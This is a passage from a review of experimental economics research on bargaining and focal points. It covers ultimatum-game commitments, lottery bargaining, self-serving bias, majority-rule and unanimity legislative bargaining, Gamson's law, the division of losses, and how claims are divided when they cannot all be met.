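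Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, looked at the question from the responder's side. Their 288 participants played 16 rounds, dividing €12 with a new opponent each time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding public commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. This reverses the usual advantage, because the proposer now faces a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A self-interested responder should insist on €10.

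No responder did, and the most common commitment was €6. The average, including a version in which both players could commit, was about €6.45. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game were much more aggressive, although the incentives were the same. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that responders held back because a commitment restricts the other player's choices, and a modest one is less likely to provoke retaliation. There were also two ways to divide the money equally. Most players ignored the €2 and split the whole sum, for €6 each, rather than splitting the €10 gain from agreement, which would have given the proposer €7 and the responder €5.

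In the version where both players could commit, proposers had nothing to gain from committing, because they could wait to see the responder's commitment and offer that amount, but many committed to half anyway. By the last rounds, players in both commitment versions were wasting almost no money, while rejections were still costly in the ordinary game. A clear demand for half apparently made agreement easier than leaving the proposer to guess what the responder would accept.

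### When there are two kinds of equality

In the ultimatum game, half of the money is usually the only obvious equal division. Alvin Roth and colleagues designed a game with two equal divisions. Players bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a personal prize. If they don't agree before time runs out, both get nothing. In an experiment Roth and Keith Murnighan published in 1982, one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5.

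The players could divide the tickets equally, which gives each a 50 percent chance of winning. On average, the first player would earn $10 and the second $2.50. Or they could equalise their average earnings. If p is the first player's chance of winning, this requires 20p = 5(1 − p), so p = 0.2. The first player takes 20 tickets, the second takes 80, and each earns $4 on average.

Nash's theory favours the first division. Each player can only win or lose, so under standard theory each cares only about the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. The Nash solution maximises p(1 − p), where p is one player's chance of winning, and this is largest when p is one half. The size of the prizes therefore makes no difference, and it should not matter whether the players know each other's prizes.

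What players knew about each other's prizes strongly affected their agreements. When Roth and Michael Malouf let players see only their own prizes in 1979, the 50–50 split was particularly common. When players knew both prizes, many agreements equalised expected earnings. Roth and Murnighan then varied what each player knew. Isoni and colleagues report in their review that agreements stayed close to 50–50 whenever the player with the $5 prize did not know both prizes, and moved towards 20–80 when that player did.

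The likely reason is that the $5 player gains from equalising the money. A $5 player who does not know about the $20 prize has no reason to object to 50–50, and a $20 player who knows about both prizes has no reason to mention the difference. The information gave the $5 player an argument without changing the chances either player could obtain or what would happen if they failed to agree. In some cases, the players compromised between the two divisions. Even when both sides could appeal to equality, the principle can have little effect until the side that benefits from it has the facts to support it.

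### Ninety seconds of live offers

Players in the lottery games chose between two payoff-based focal points, but those games do not show whether labels still matter once people can talk. Schelling thought labels would still matter, because an open negotiation with a deadline ends in a final moment when the parties can no longer talk. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues tested this in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014) by adding live negotiation to their bargaining table.

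The two players had 90 seconds to divide the discs. Each could click a disc to claim it and click again to drop it, and both could see all the current claims. A disc that both had claimed turned yellow and blinked. Either player could tick a box to accept the current claims, and the agreement became final once both had ticked. If time ran out first, the claims at that moment counted. As before, any overlap left both players with nothing. A player could therefore hold out until the final seconds and still avoid that outcome by dropping the disputed discs.

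Live offers greatly reduced how much money players lost. The table shows the share of the money they secured with live offers and in the earlier silent experiment.

| Values of the two discs | Closeness cue | Silent claims | Live offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | No | 46.7% | 98.6% |
| £5 and £5 | Yes | 84.4% | 98.6% |
| £6 and £5 | No | 48.6% | 95.8% |
| £6 and £5 | Yes | 64.8% | 97.2% |
| £8 and £3 | No | 45.7% | 80.2% |
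| £8 and £3 | Yes | 51.4% | 76.0% |

When players could make live offers, the closeness cue no longer helped them reach agreement, but it still influenced who got which disc. When the discs were worth £6 and £5, 58 percent of pairs gave the £6 disc to the player beside it and 39 percent gave it to the other player. At £8 and £3, the figures were 39 and 35 percent, and almost a quarter of the pairs failed to agree. Pairs followed the cue most often when the discs were worth the same. With two £5 discs, each player took the nearer one in 85 percent of pairs.

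Isoni and colleagues explain how a cue in the layout can favour one player without making agreement more likely. Suppose some players ignore the layout and are always tough or always soft, while others are tough when the layout favours them and soft when it does not. The second group shifts the average result towards the favoured side. But its members may still meet opponents who are always tough, so the number of failed deals need not fall.

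In other games, the layout suggested an unequal split. In one, six discs worth £10 in total were placed with £4 on one side and £6 on the other. 12.5 percent of pairs followed the layout, while 79 percent divided the discs so that each player got £5. When the sides held £3 and £7, no pairs followed the layout and 82 percent split the money equally.

Players put efficiency, meaning that no money went unclaimed, even ahead of equality. In one game, seven discs were worth £11, with £5 on each side and a £1 disc in the middle. Each player could have taken the £5 on their own side and left the £1 disc. None of the 72 pairs did so, and 94 percent agreed on £6 and £5. Players chose the most equal of the efficient divisions and used the layout mainly to decide who would get the larger share.

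The ranking of efficiency above equality comes from a fairly easy test, however. In all of these games, moving from the best equal division to the least unequal efficient one gave one player the spare pound and left the other with the same £5. The games do not show what people would do if a larger total required one of them to take less than an equal share. Other experiments offer little help because, as *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* points out, the equal division also had the largest total in nearly all earlier work showing the pull of equal earnings. The participants in the bargaining table experiment also met the same three opponents repeatedly, which may have made them less aggressive than strangers would be.

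People may put efficiency first only because talking makes it easy to achieve. In *Real-time tacit bargaining, payoff focality, and coordination complexity* (Luhan, Poulsen and Roos, 2017), players silently claimed assets for four minutes while their earnings accumulated. In one game, the first asset was worth 8 to player 1 and 20 to player 2, and the second was worth 6 and 8. If player 1 held the first asset throughout and player 2 held the second, each earned 8. They could average 10 each by taking turns. Player 1 would hold both assets half the time, earning 14, and only the second asset the other half, earning 6 while player 2 earned 20 from the first. Many pairs settled for steady earnings that were equal but lower, because the better arrangement required them to coordinate their timing without talking.

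### Precedents that players learn

Players in these experiments usually had little shared history. In 1983, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker tested the effect of past experience using a lottery game with one prize four times as large as the other. Participants unknowingly played their early games against a computer program, which was set to accept only equal chances of winning with some participants and only equal expected earnings with others. When the participants later bargained with one another, they mostly kept to the division they had learned. The game was the same for everyone, so a difference in past experience was enough to make different divisions focal.

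Ken Binmore and colleagues found in 1993 that such a precedent can also wear off. In a version of Nash's demand game, they used computer players to train groups to expect one of several divisions, including the Nash solution. The groups started near the division they had learned, but many drifted away from it as members adjusted to one another's demands. They ended at divisions from which no individual had a reason to move. Afterwards, participants tended to describe as fair whatever their own group had settled on.

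Together, the two experiments suggest that a precedent lasts when it is already an equilibrium, or close to one, and that people's sense of fairness can follow their habits. This makes it harder to treat a stated belief about fairness as an independent cause of agreement. In a long relationship, the parties may come to think a division is fair because they are used to it.

### Self-serving bias

When several principles are available and the parties have no common history, each side may sincerely judge the principle that gives it more to be the fair one. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews the evidence, much of it from their experiments with Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer.

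Participants negotiated in pairs over a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same case materials. If they failed to settle within 30 minutes, the award a judge had already set would apply, and delay cost both sides money. Before negotiating, each privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement.

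On average, plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. Neither side had any reason to exaggerate, because the other would not see the answers and a wrong guess forfeited the bonus. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

This was only a correlation, so in a second experiment the researchers varied when participants learned their roles. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading the case, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterward. Both groups had the same evidence and the same incentives to settle. The main difference was that the first group had read the evidence as plaintiffs or defendants, and so found more in it to support their own side.

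Warning people about the bias did not help. Participants who read a description of it expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct their own estimates. Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating did help, lowering the rate of impasse to 4 percent, compared with 35 percent in a control group.

Self-serving bias undermines the shared expectation that a focal point depends on. In the lawsuit, each side overestimated how far a neutral person would agree with it, so each could mistake the other's reasonable offer for an attempt at exploitation. The same bias can arise in the lottery games and the quiz versions of the ultimatum game, where each player can find a respectable argument for a larger share. More information sometimes gives people more common ground, but it can also give them more arguments for their own side. The bias should be weakest where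 there is only one simple candidate for a focal point, such as an equal split of money that neither player earned.

### Very large sums and experienced negotiators

Most of these participants were students bargaining over amounts they could afford to lose. Earlier ultimatum experiments with larger sums had found little change in rejections. But proposers seldom make very low offers, so those experiments recorded few responses to such offers, which are the decisions that matter most. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, reports an experiment in villages in northeast India that addressed this problem. The researchers worded the instructions to encourage low offers and varied the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth many months of local wages.

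Responders became less likely to reject a given percentage as the total grew. When the total was 20,000 rupees, they rejected only one of 24 offers. Rejecting a tenth of that total meant giving up 2,000 rupees, which is a lot to pay to punish someone. The result suggests that rejection depends on how much money a person gives up as well as on how unfair the share is. It also suggests that responders' reputation for refusing low offers protects them less when the stakes are high, at least if the responders are individuals who badly need the money.

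Experience seems to have the opposite effect. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 policy and business leaders play the ultimatum game. The leaders had an average of 21 years of experience in areas such as international diplomacy and policy strategy. They were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and those with more experience tended to demand more. The study does not show whether a career in negotiation teaches people to hold out or whether people who hold out are more likely to enter such careers. Either way, it does not support the idea that professionals behave more like the self-interested responder of the theory.

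The two studies differ in their participants as well as in the size of the sums. A villager decides alone and keeps the money, while a diplomat or an executive is used to bargaining on behalf of others, often with people they will meet again, so accepting a poor offer may invite more poor offers. Neither study tested experienced negotiators with a sum large enough to change their lives or their institutions, so it is uncertain whether they would still refuse a low share.

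## Dividing among three or more parties by vote

In the games described so far, either side could block an agreement. Under majority rule, players can be left out of the winning coalition, so they may accept less to get in.

### The Baron–Ferejohn game

Most experiments on this problem use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. In the game, n players divide a sum, and a proposal needs q votes to pass.

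1. Chance selects one player, who proposes a division.
2. Everyone votes on it.
3. If at least q players vote yes, they divide the money that way and the game ends.
4. If not, the sum shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous size, and chance selects a proposer again.

The fraction δ is the discount factor. When δ is 1, delay costs nothing.

Because the first proposal to pass is final, nobody can overturn it with a better offer to one of the winners. The game still has many equilibria. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey by the economist Marina Agranov, notes that any division can be an equilibrium if the group is large enough and players lose little enough from delay. Theorists usually reduce the number of equilibria by assuming that players ignore what happened in earlier rounds.

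Under that assumption, all n players are in the same position before a new round starts, so each can expect an average of 1/n of whatever remains, which is worth δ/n of the present sum. A player who cares only about money will therefore vote for any proposal that pays at least that much. The proposer gives δ/n to each of q − 1 partners and nothing to anyone else, and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

With five players, three votes needed and δ = 1, the proposer gets 0.6, two partners get 0.2 each, and the other two players get nothing. A partner has no reason to hold out for more than 0.2. If the proposal fails, that player has a one-in-five chance of proposing and keeping 0.6, a two-in-five chance of being a partner again, and a two-in-five chance of getting nothing, which averages 0.2. The risk of exclusion lets the proposer keep three times as much as a partner, even though delay doesn't reduce the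 value of what is being divided. If all five had to agree, the same formula would give everyone 0.2.

The five players could also notice two simpler divisions, both equal splits. All five could take a fifth each, or three could take a third each and leave the other two with nothing. Both divisions are payoff-based focal points.

### What groups do under majority rule

Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from all the majority-rule experiments on this game through 2018. Minimum winning coalitions were the most common outcome, proposers asked for more than they offered others, and most groups agreed without delay. All three results fit the theory, and groups came closer to its predictions as they gained experience.

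Experience matters partly because many people start by proposing an equal split among everyone and later abandon it. In Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Oxford students divided £20 in groups of three, and the sum shrank by 10 percent after each failed proposal. In the first game, about half of the proposals were three-way equal splits, and a fifth left someone with nothing. Over the last ten of the 15 games, more than three-quarters of proposals left someone with nothing, and equal splits stayed below 15 percent.

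Proposers divided the money more equally within the coalition than across the whole group. The theory predicts that a partner in this game will get about 30 percent, but when proposers left one player out, they offered the other an average of 42 percent. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg found a similar pattern with a much higher cost of delay. Half the money disappeared after each failed proposal, which should have let proposers take nearly everything.

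| Group and voting rule | Predicted share for the proposer | Most common demand by proposers | First-round proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, majority | 83% | 50% | 88% |
| Three players, unanimity | 66% | 34% | 74% |
| Seven players, majority | 76% | 25% | 75% |
| Seven players, unanimity | 52% | 15% | 67% |

People most often demand an equal share, give or take rounding. Under majority rule, that means an equal split among the members of a minimum winning coalition, which has two members in a group of three and four in a group of seven. Under unanimity, it means an equal split among the whole group.

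Some proposers still gave money to everyone under majority rule. In groups of seven, 45 percent of proposals gave money to exactly four people and 42 percent gave money to all seven. In groups of three, some proposers gave a small amount to the player whose vote they did not need, perhaps out of charity or in case their partner disliked seeing someone get nothing. Under majority rule, proposers demanded an average of 1.75 times an equal share in groups of seven and 1.21 times in groups of three.

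Proposers settle for so little because their partners would reject the share predicted for them. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, had Ohio State students divide $30 in groups of three, with no cost of delay. In theory, a partner should accept $10, but inexperienced players rejected 26 percent of offers from $10 to just under $14.50, and only 7 percent of offers between $14.50 and $15. Given those rejection rates, proposers' actual offers were close to the ones that would have earned them the most. With equal voting power, experienced proposers kept an average of 55 percent in the proposals that passed, compared with a predicted 67 percent.

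Fréchette and colleagues call the share that partners insisted on a "behavioral focal point". This explanation fits the votes better than a general dislike of inequality does, because players voted almost entirely on their own share and paid little attention to whether somebody else would get nothing.

Fear of retaliation may also lead proposers to ask for less. In pooled data, Baranski and Morton found that after a proposal failed, players tended to retaliate against the person who had made it and those who had supported it. Fréchette and colleagues had found no clear sign of retaliation, but a single experiment produces few failed proposals to analyze. The pooled result also contradicts the assumption that players ignore earlier rounds, which theorists rely on to single out the 60–20–20 division.

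### When nobody can tell who is weak

A selfish proposer looks for the partner who will accept the least, and in a longer negotiation that partner can be hard to identify. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must divide $100 by majority vote in at most three rounds, with Alice proposing first, Bob second and Carol third. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets $10, Bob $20 and Carol $30.

Carol can end up with nothing, even though she has the last proposal and the most to fall back on. In the third round, she would buy Alice's vote for $10, keep $90 and leave Bob with nothing. Carol's vote would therefore cost Bob $90 in the second round, so he would also buy Alice's for $10 and leave Carol with nothing. This means Carol has nothing to gain by rejecting Alice's first proposal, even if Alice asks for the whole $100.

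*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on games of this kind with one, two or three rounds. In the one-round game, students at the California Institute of Technology easily identified the weak partner. When they left one player out, they asked for an average of 77 percent for themselves, and only 9 percent of these offers were equal splits within the coalition. In three-round games, a quarter of the offers that left one player out went to someone other than the weak partner. Offers to the weak partner left the proposer with just over half, and 62 percent of them were equal splits. At the University of California, Irvine, where students have lower average mathematics scores, the share of equal splits in offers to the weak partner rose from 12 percent in one-round games to as much as 90 percent in three-round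 games.

Voters also changed, showing no sign of caring about fairness in the one-round games but taking it into account in the three-round games. This made the equal offers close to the most profitable ones available. A likely explanation is that players who cannot work out what they are worth fall back on an equal share and expect others to do the same. A fixed taste for fairness cannot explain the change, since it would have affected the one-round games as well. But complexity does not always make outcomes more equal. In a 1985 experiment on two-person bargaining, Ken Binmore and colleagues found less equal outcomes in a two-round game than in a one-round game.

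### Choosing the members of the coalition

An equal split within the coalition determines the shares but not who receives them. When the players are identical, the proposer can only pick partners at random, but a label can give the proposer a reason to choose one player over another. Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, sorted people into groups by which paintings they preferred, then had them divide money in threes by majority vote. When two of the three came from the same group, they more often split the money between themselves, and the third player earned significantly less. The shared taste in paintings may have made that pair the obvious coalition, or the players may simply have wanted to favour their own group, and the results fit both explanations.

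Communication can also determine the division, and its effect depends on who can hear it. Agranov and Chloe Tergiman (2014) let members of five-person committees send messages to anyone they chose before a majority vote. Members used private messages to tell the proposer how little they would accept. The proposer accepted the lowest offers and kept significantly more than proposers in committees without messages. Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel found that members of three-person groups also competed in this way.

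The effect of private and public talk is clearest in an experiment by David Baron, Renee Bowen and Salvatore Nunnari, which *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes. Three-person committees repeatedly divided a budget. Without communication, less than a third of outcomes were minimum winning coalitions. Private chat raised the figure to nearly half. In public chat, where it is awkward to propose leaving out someone who is listening, such coalitions almost disappeared and divisions that included everyone became more common.

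Committees that meet repeatedly also divide more equally than the one-off experiments suggest, provided nobody can hold on to the right to propose. Agranov, Christopher Cotton and Tergiman (2020) compared two versions of a repeated game. When the proposer was chosen at random each time, most outcomes were equal splits among all members. When a proposer could stay in office with majority support, the same person often kept the role for a long time, gave the same partners the same shares, and ended up with much more than the other members. Slightly over half of the coalitions in that version were just large enough to win the vote.

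### Requiring everyone's consent

Under unanimity, a proposer cannot leave anyone out. In both of Miller and Vanberg's experiments, nearly all unanimity proposals gave every player a substantial share. But unanimity also delayed agreement. In the first experiment, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule, compared with 70 percent under unanimity. The gap was similar for groups of three in the second experiment.

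The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had predicted this trade-off in 1962. The more people must agree, the less likely a decision is to harm any of them, but the more each can gain by holding out. Miller and Vanberg's first experiment supported the idea that a veto makes people tougher. Players offered about 30 percent, the share at which they should in theory be indifferent between accepting and rejecting, rejected it 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. A player who rejects an offer under majority rule may be left out of the next one and get nothing, which cannot happen under unanimity.

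The second experiment did not confirm this. Once Miller and Vanberg allowed for what each player was offered, unanimity did not make people more likely to vote no, and in groups of seven it made them more likely to vote yes. Much of the delay may come from the number of people who have to agree. In groups of seven under unanimity, players voted yes on other people's proposals 91 percent of the time. If those votes were independent, all six of the other players would vote yes only 57 percent of the time. Proposals actually passed 67 percent of the time, because votes on the same proposal tended to go the same way.

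When Agranov and Tergiman let members of committees that needed unanimity exchange messages, delays became much rarer and outcomes more equal. Most messages were public and concerned fairness. Under majority rule, communication had instead increased the proposer's share. But Anna Merkel and Vanberg ran a version in which every second of talk increased the chance that the game would end without a deal. Groups under unanimity talked longer and failed to agree more often, especially when their disagreement payoffs were unequal.

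Delay can also be worthwhile. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2020), the amount to divide was uncertain, so a committee could gain by waiting for a larger sum. Committees that needed unanimity did at least as well as majority committees, and much better when the expected gain from waiting was large. Majority committees agreed too quickly. The case against unanimity is therefore strongest when the resource shrinks while people argue over it.

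When groups can pick their own rule, they seem to weigh these costs much as Buchanan and Tullock expected. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) found that groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when reaching a decision was expensive and a bad decision would do them little harm.

Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter (2010) gave a veto to only one member of a three-person committee, rather than to all three. The veto player got significantly more than other proposers did, though less than the theory predicts, and agreements took longer. In a repeated version by Nunnari, the veto player's share gradually grew, and divisions that gave that player most of the money tended to last. Equality under unanimity seems to depend on everyone having the same power to refuse.

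### Do more votes bring a larger share?

The players in these experiments usually had one vote each. In parliaments and companies, some parties control many more votes than others, which suggests another simple division. In 1961, the sociologist William Gamson proposed that members of a winning coalition share its gains in proportion to the votes or seats each contributes. Political scientists take this claim, known as Gamson's law, seriously because it describes well how coalition governments divide cabinet posts.

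Fréchette and colleagues tested Gamson's law by giving two players 45 votes each and a third player 9. A proposal needed 50 of the 99 votes, so any two players could pass one and no player could pass one alone. The extra votes therefore brought no extra power. By Gamson's law, a player with 45 votes should always choose the small player as a partner and keep 45/54 of the money, or 83 percent. The Baron–Ferejohn theory predicts that whoever proposes will keep 67 percent, however many votes they have.

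How many votes players held made little difference to how much they asked for. When everyone had the same chance of proposing, inexperienced players with 45 votes asked for an average of 53 percent and those with 9 votes asked for 48 percent. Among experienced players, the figures were 53 and 52 percent. Players almost always rejected offers below $10 out of $30, although Gamson's law predicts that the player with 9 votes would accept $5.

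Even so, a standard statistical analysis of the same data seemed to support Gamson. When players' chances of proposing were proportional to their votes, those with more votes received more on average because they proposed more often and proposers kept the larger share. To check this explanation, Fréchette and colleagues simulated players who followed the Baron–Ferejohn theory exactly. The simulated data also showed a strong link between votes and shares. Some of the evidence for proportional sharing in real governments could therefore come from the custom of letting the largest party try first to form a coalition. But the link is tighter in real governments than in the laboratory, perhaps because larger parties often have more real power.

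The same researchers ran a test more favorable to proportional sharing in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (2004). Three players, two with two votes each and one with a single vote, divided $50 by making demands in turn. Two players could close a deal as soon as their demands added up to $50 or less. Non-cooperative bargaining theory predicts that the two partners split the money evenly, while Gamson's law predicts that a player with two votes gets two-thirds when joining the player with one. When players kept whatever they won, coalition partners split the money almost equally.

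In another version, players with two votes took home only half of what they won, as if they had to share it with a colleague. If the two sides split the money equally, two-vote players would take home half as much as their partner, so a two-to-one division was both fairer and closer to Gamson's law. At first, 55 percent of the one-vote players in minimum winning coalitions got a share closer to Gamson's prediction than to an even split. Among experienced players the figure was 27 percent, and in their last five games it was zero. People learned to ignore both the votes and the difference in take-home pay once they saw that every side was equally necessary.

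However, an earlier laboratory study by Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton found shares that were either proportional to votes or closer to equal. Work can also affect the division, since groups that had earned their budget settled somewhere between equal and proportional shares.

### Dividing a loss

Parties sometimes have to share a burden, such as the cost of cutting emissions or the nuisance of a waste site. *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses* (Kim and Lim, 2019) shows that the results for losses are not the results for gains with the signs reversed.

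A proposer who divides a gain can always try to keep more of it, but one who divides a loss can do no better than bear none of it. Suppose three players vote by majority on who bears a penalty that grows by 20 percent after each failed proposal. A player who votes no can expect to bear a third of the larger penalty, which is 40 percent of the present one, and so should accept any share up to 40 percent. The proposer could put 40 percent on one player and 60 percent on the other, or the whole penalty on one of them. Either proposal would pass and leave the proposer with none of the penalty, so the proposer has no self-interested reason to prefer one to the other.

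Kim and Lim tested this with 271 students in Hong Kong. Each began with 400 tokens, and each group had to give up 50 tokens per member. Under majority rule, groups of three put almost the entire loss on one person. In groups of five, about a third of the proposals that passed put everything on one person, and most of the rest put half on each of two people. Nearly all passed on the first vote. The winners treated one another equally, as in the games about gains, but here none of them gave up any tokens.

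A proposer has a practical reason to put the loss on as few people as possible. In a group of five, such a proposal can win every vote but the victim's, so it will pass even if one other player votes no by mistake. It is also easy to understand, whereas the more even division requires players to calculate what they could expect from another round.

Under unanimity, everyone bore part of the loss. Proposers took on more of it than the theory predicts, and in groups of three their share was not significantly smaller than anyone else's. By the last five games, these groups needed fewer than 1.5 votes on average to agree. Kim and Lim mention climate summits as an example of dividing a loss. Since a country can generally refuse to join a climate agreement, the unanimity results are probably the better guide to such talks.

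The students were anonymous and could not communicate, and the groups changed after every game. A victim who could complain or retaliate later might be harder to single out.

### Bargaining without a fixed procedure

In most real negotiations, no rule determines who may make the next proposal. Experiments on bargaining without such a rule go back to at least 1954, when Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering reported on groups that talked face to face and formed whatever coalitions they liked. Coalition partners tended to split their gains evenly.

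Later experiments found that a party can lose by looking strong. In a typical game, three players have 4, 3 and 2 votes, and a coalition needs at least 5 to win. Any two players can win together, so all three have equal power. Yet the player with the most votes often ends up outside the coalition. Psychologists call this the strength-is-weakness effect. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) reproduced it in a laboratory and on two online platforms.

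Wissink and colleagues trace the effect to the idea that shares should match resources. Strong players claim more because they have more, so a coalition with them leaves less for the others. Weak players expect this and turn to each other from the start. Proportionality therefore shapes what people claim and expect in these games, but a party that relies on it can end up with nothing. Thinking about how the others see the situation might help a strong player. In *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, a recent experiment with 242 groups playing a 4–3–2 game, people who were already inclined to take others' perspectives did better at forming coalitions, but prompting players to do so did not help.

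Real strength can have the same drawback if a deal is not final. In *Too Big to Prevail*, coalition members could ask to renegotiate their shares after the coalition had formed, so a player could suffer from being too strong. Potential partners have reason to avoid someone who could demand more later, even if that player's first offer is generous, unless the player can commit to the offer.

Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, modelled cooperation as a series of acts of acceptance, in which one player lets another act on their behalf. Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten tested the idea on human players in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012). In groups of three, players could hand their power to an agent, who then divided the coalition's earnings however they liked. Agents could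 gain by keeping more in any one round, but they also needed the others to accept them again. Strong players often took more in a single round, but total earnings over all the rounds were fairly even.

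## Dividing when the parties hold unequal claims

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers supplied the money and no player had done more than another to deserve it. In real disputes, the parties usually have unequal claims. Creditors have lent different amounts, partners have done different amounts of work, and a government may have promised more to one group than to another. When there is too little to meet every claim, an equal split can give one party more than it is owed, and a split proportional to their claims may seem just as obvious.

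### Neutral judges and paid negotiators

Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, put similar claims problems to people with nothing to gain from the answer and to people bargaining for money. The bargainers, pairs of students in Vienna, first took a general knowledge quiz, and the one in each pair with more correct answers earned the larger claim on a budget of 2,490 points. The claims were 1,640 and 850 in some pairs and 1,980 and 510 in others. A dice roll then usually cut the budget to 2,050. The players had 15 minutes to agree on how to divide what was left. If they failed, neither got anything, so the claims did not change what either player could gain or lose by refusing a deal.

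Another 59 students read about a similar case and wrote down the division they thought a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The table shows the share of the reduced budget that went to the larger claimant.

| | Claims of 1,640 and 850 | Claims of 1,980 and 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Constrained equal awards | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Proportional rule | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Constrained equal losses | 69.3% | 85.9% |
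| Average neutral judgment | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Average negotiated agreement | 57.3% | 58.5% |

In both versions, the proportional rule was the closest match for more of the neutral judgments than any other rule. When the claims were more unequal, the judgments varied more, and their average was about four percentage points below the proportional share, close to the share under constrained equal awards. Rounding may explain some of that gap, since the students mostly answered in multiples of 50 points.

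The negotiators settled much closer to half, and the size of the gap between their claims made almost no difference to the average. The claims still had some effect, since every agreement in a control experiment with no quiz and no claims was an equal split.

Gächter and Riedl ranked the rules by their distance from each agreement and conclude that the agreements were closest to constrained equal awards, which had the best average rank. But when the claims were 1,980 and 510, 15 of the 22 agreements were nearest to an equal split and only five were nearest to constrained equal awards. An equal split gives 1,025 points to a player who had earned a claim to 510. The average agreement gave that player about 850, more than any standard rule for claims problems would allow. Nine of the 40 pairs failed to agree.

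In the working-paper version of *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2004) also report describing the rules to a new group of students and asking for a ranking. Among students with the less unequal claims, 27 of 31 ranked the proportional rule first, as did 19 of 29 with the more unequal claims. More than half of each group ranked the equal split last.

Their explanation is that the negotiators had two focal points, a proportional split based on their claims and an equal split based on their identical disagreement payoffs. Constrained equal awards was an attractive compromise because it lies between the two. This also explains why agreements varied about twice as much when the claims were more unequal, since the two focal points were then further apart.

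*Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) reports a related experiment on what negotiators thought was fair. Pairs bargained over a reduced budget that could not cover their claims of 1,660 and 830. Just before bargaining, each of the 90 participants privately said how a neutral arbitrator would divide the money. Players with the smaller claim felt a strong obligation to accept less than half. Participants' judgments were correlated with their opening offers, concessions and final agreements. Pairs whose judgments conflicted took longer to settle, and the conflict helped to explain why some agreed only at the last minute. Gächter and Riedl call such a claim a "moral property right" because it influenced the bargaining even though it no longer had any practical force.

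### Coordinating on a rule

Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, removed the negotiation and left only the problem of choosing a rule. Three players had claims of 49, 46 and 5 on an amount of 20. Each silently picked one of three rules, which gave these awards:

| Rule | Claim of 49 | Claim of 46 | Claim of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
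| Proportional | 9.8 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Constrained equal losses | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

Players received their award only if a majority picked the same rule they did. Otherwise they got nothing and paid a small fine. Under any of the three rules, all players could receive their awards as long as everyone chose that rule.

The players, students in Alicante, repeated the game for 20 rounds with changing partners. In sessions that presented the game as the bankruptcy of a bank, all three players chose the proportional rule in 55 percent of groups in the first ten rounds and 89 percent in the last ten. In sessions that showed only the payoffs, the figures were 28 and 66 percent. The players in a group hardly ever all chose either of the other rules. In the last ten rounds of the bankruptcy version, players with the smallest claim chose the proportional rule 93 percent of the time, although it paid them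 1 and constrained equal awards would have paid them 5.

The proportional rule was the natural compromise in this game because it was the best rule for the middle claimant and the second best for the other two. One player recalled that everyone had pursued their own favourite rule until they saw that they were all losing money. But the payoffs were the same in both versions, so compromise alone does not explain why the bankruptcy story made agreement so much more common.

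The students also played three games in which the procedure let one player impose a favourite rule by choosing it. At least 96 percent of these games ended with that rule, whether it suited the largest, the middle or the smallest claimant. The proportional rule helped players who needed one another's agreement, but it did not restrain those who could get their way without agreement.

### What the claims are for

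Herrero and colleagues then gave the same numbers to 164 other students and asked them to act as arbitrators in six different situations.

| Who holds the claims | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors in a failed bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Its shareholders | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Charities that the bank had promised to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Creditors of someone who has died | 15% | 75% | 10% |
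| Sons to whom a father promised money | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Taxpayers with different incomes | 11% | 56% | 33% |

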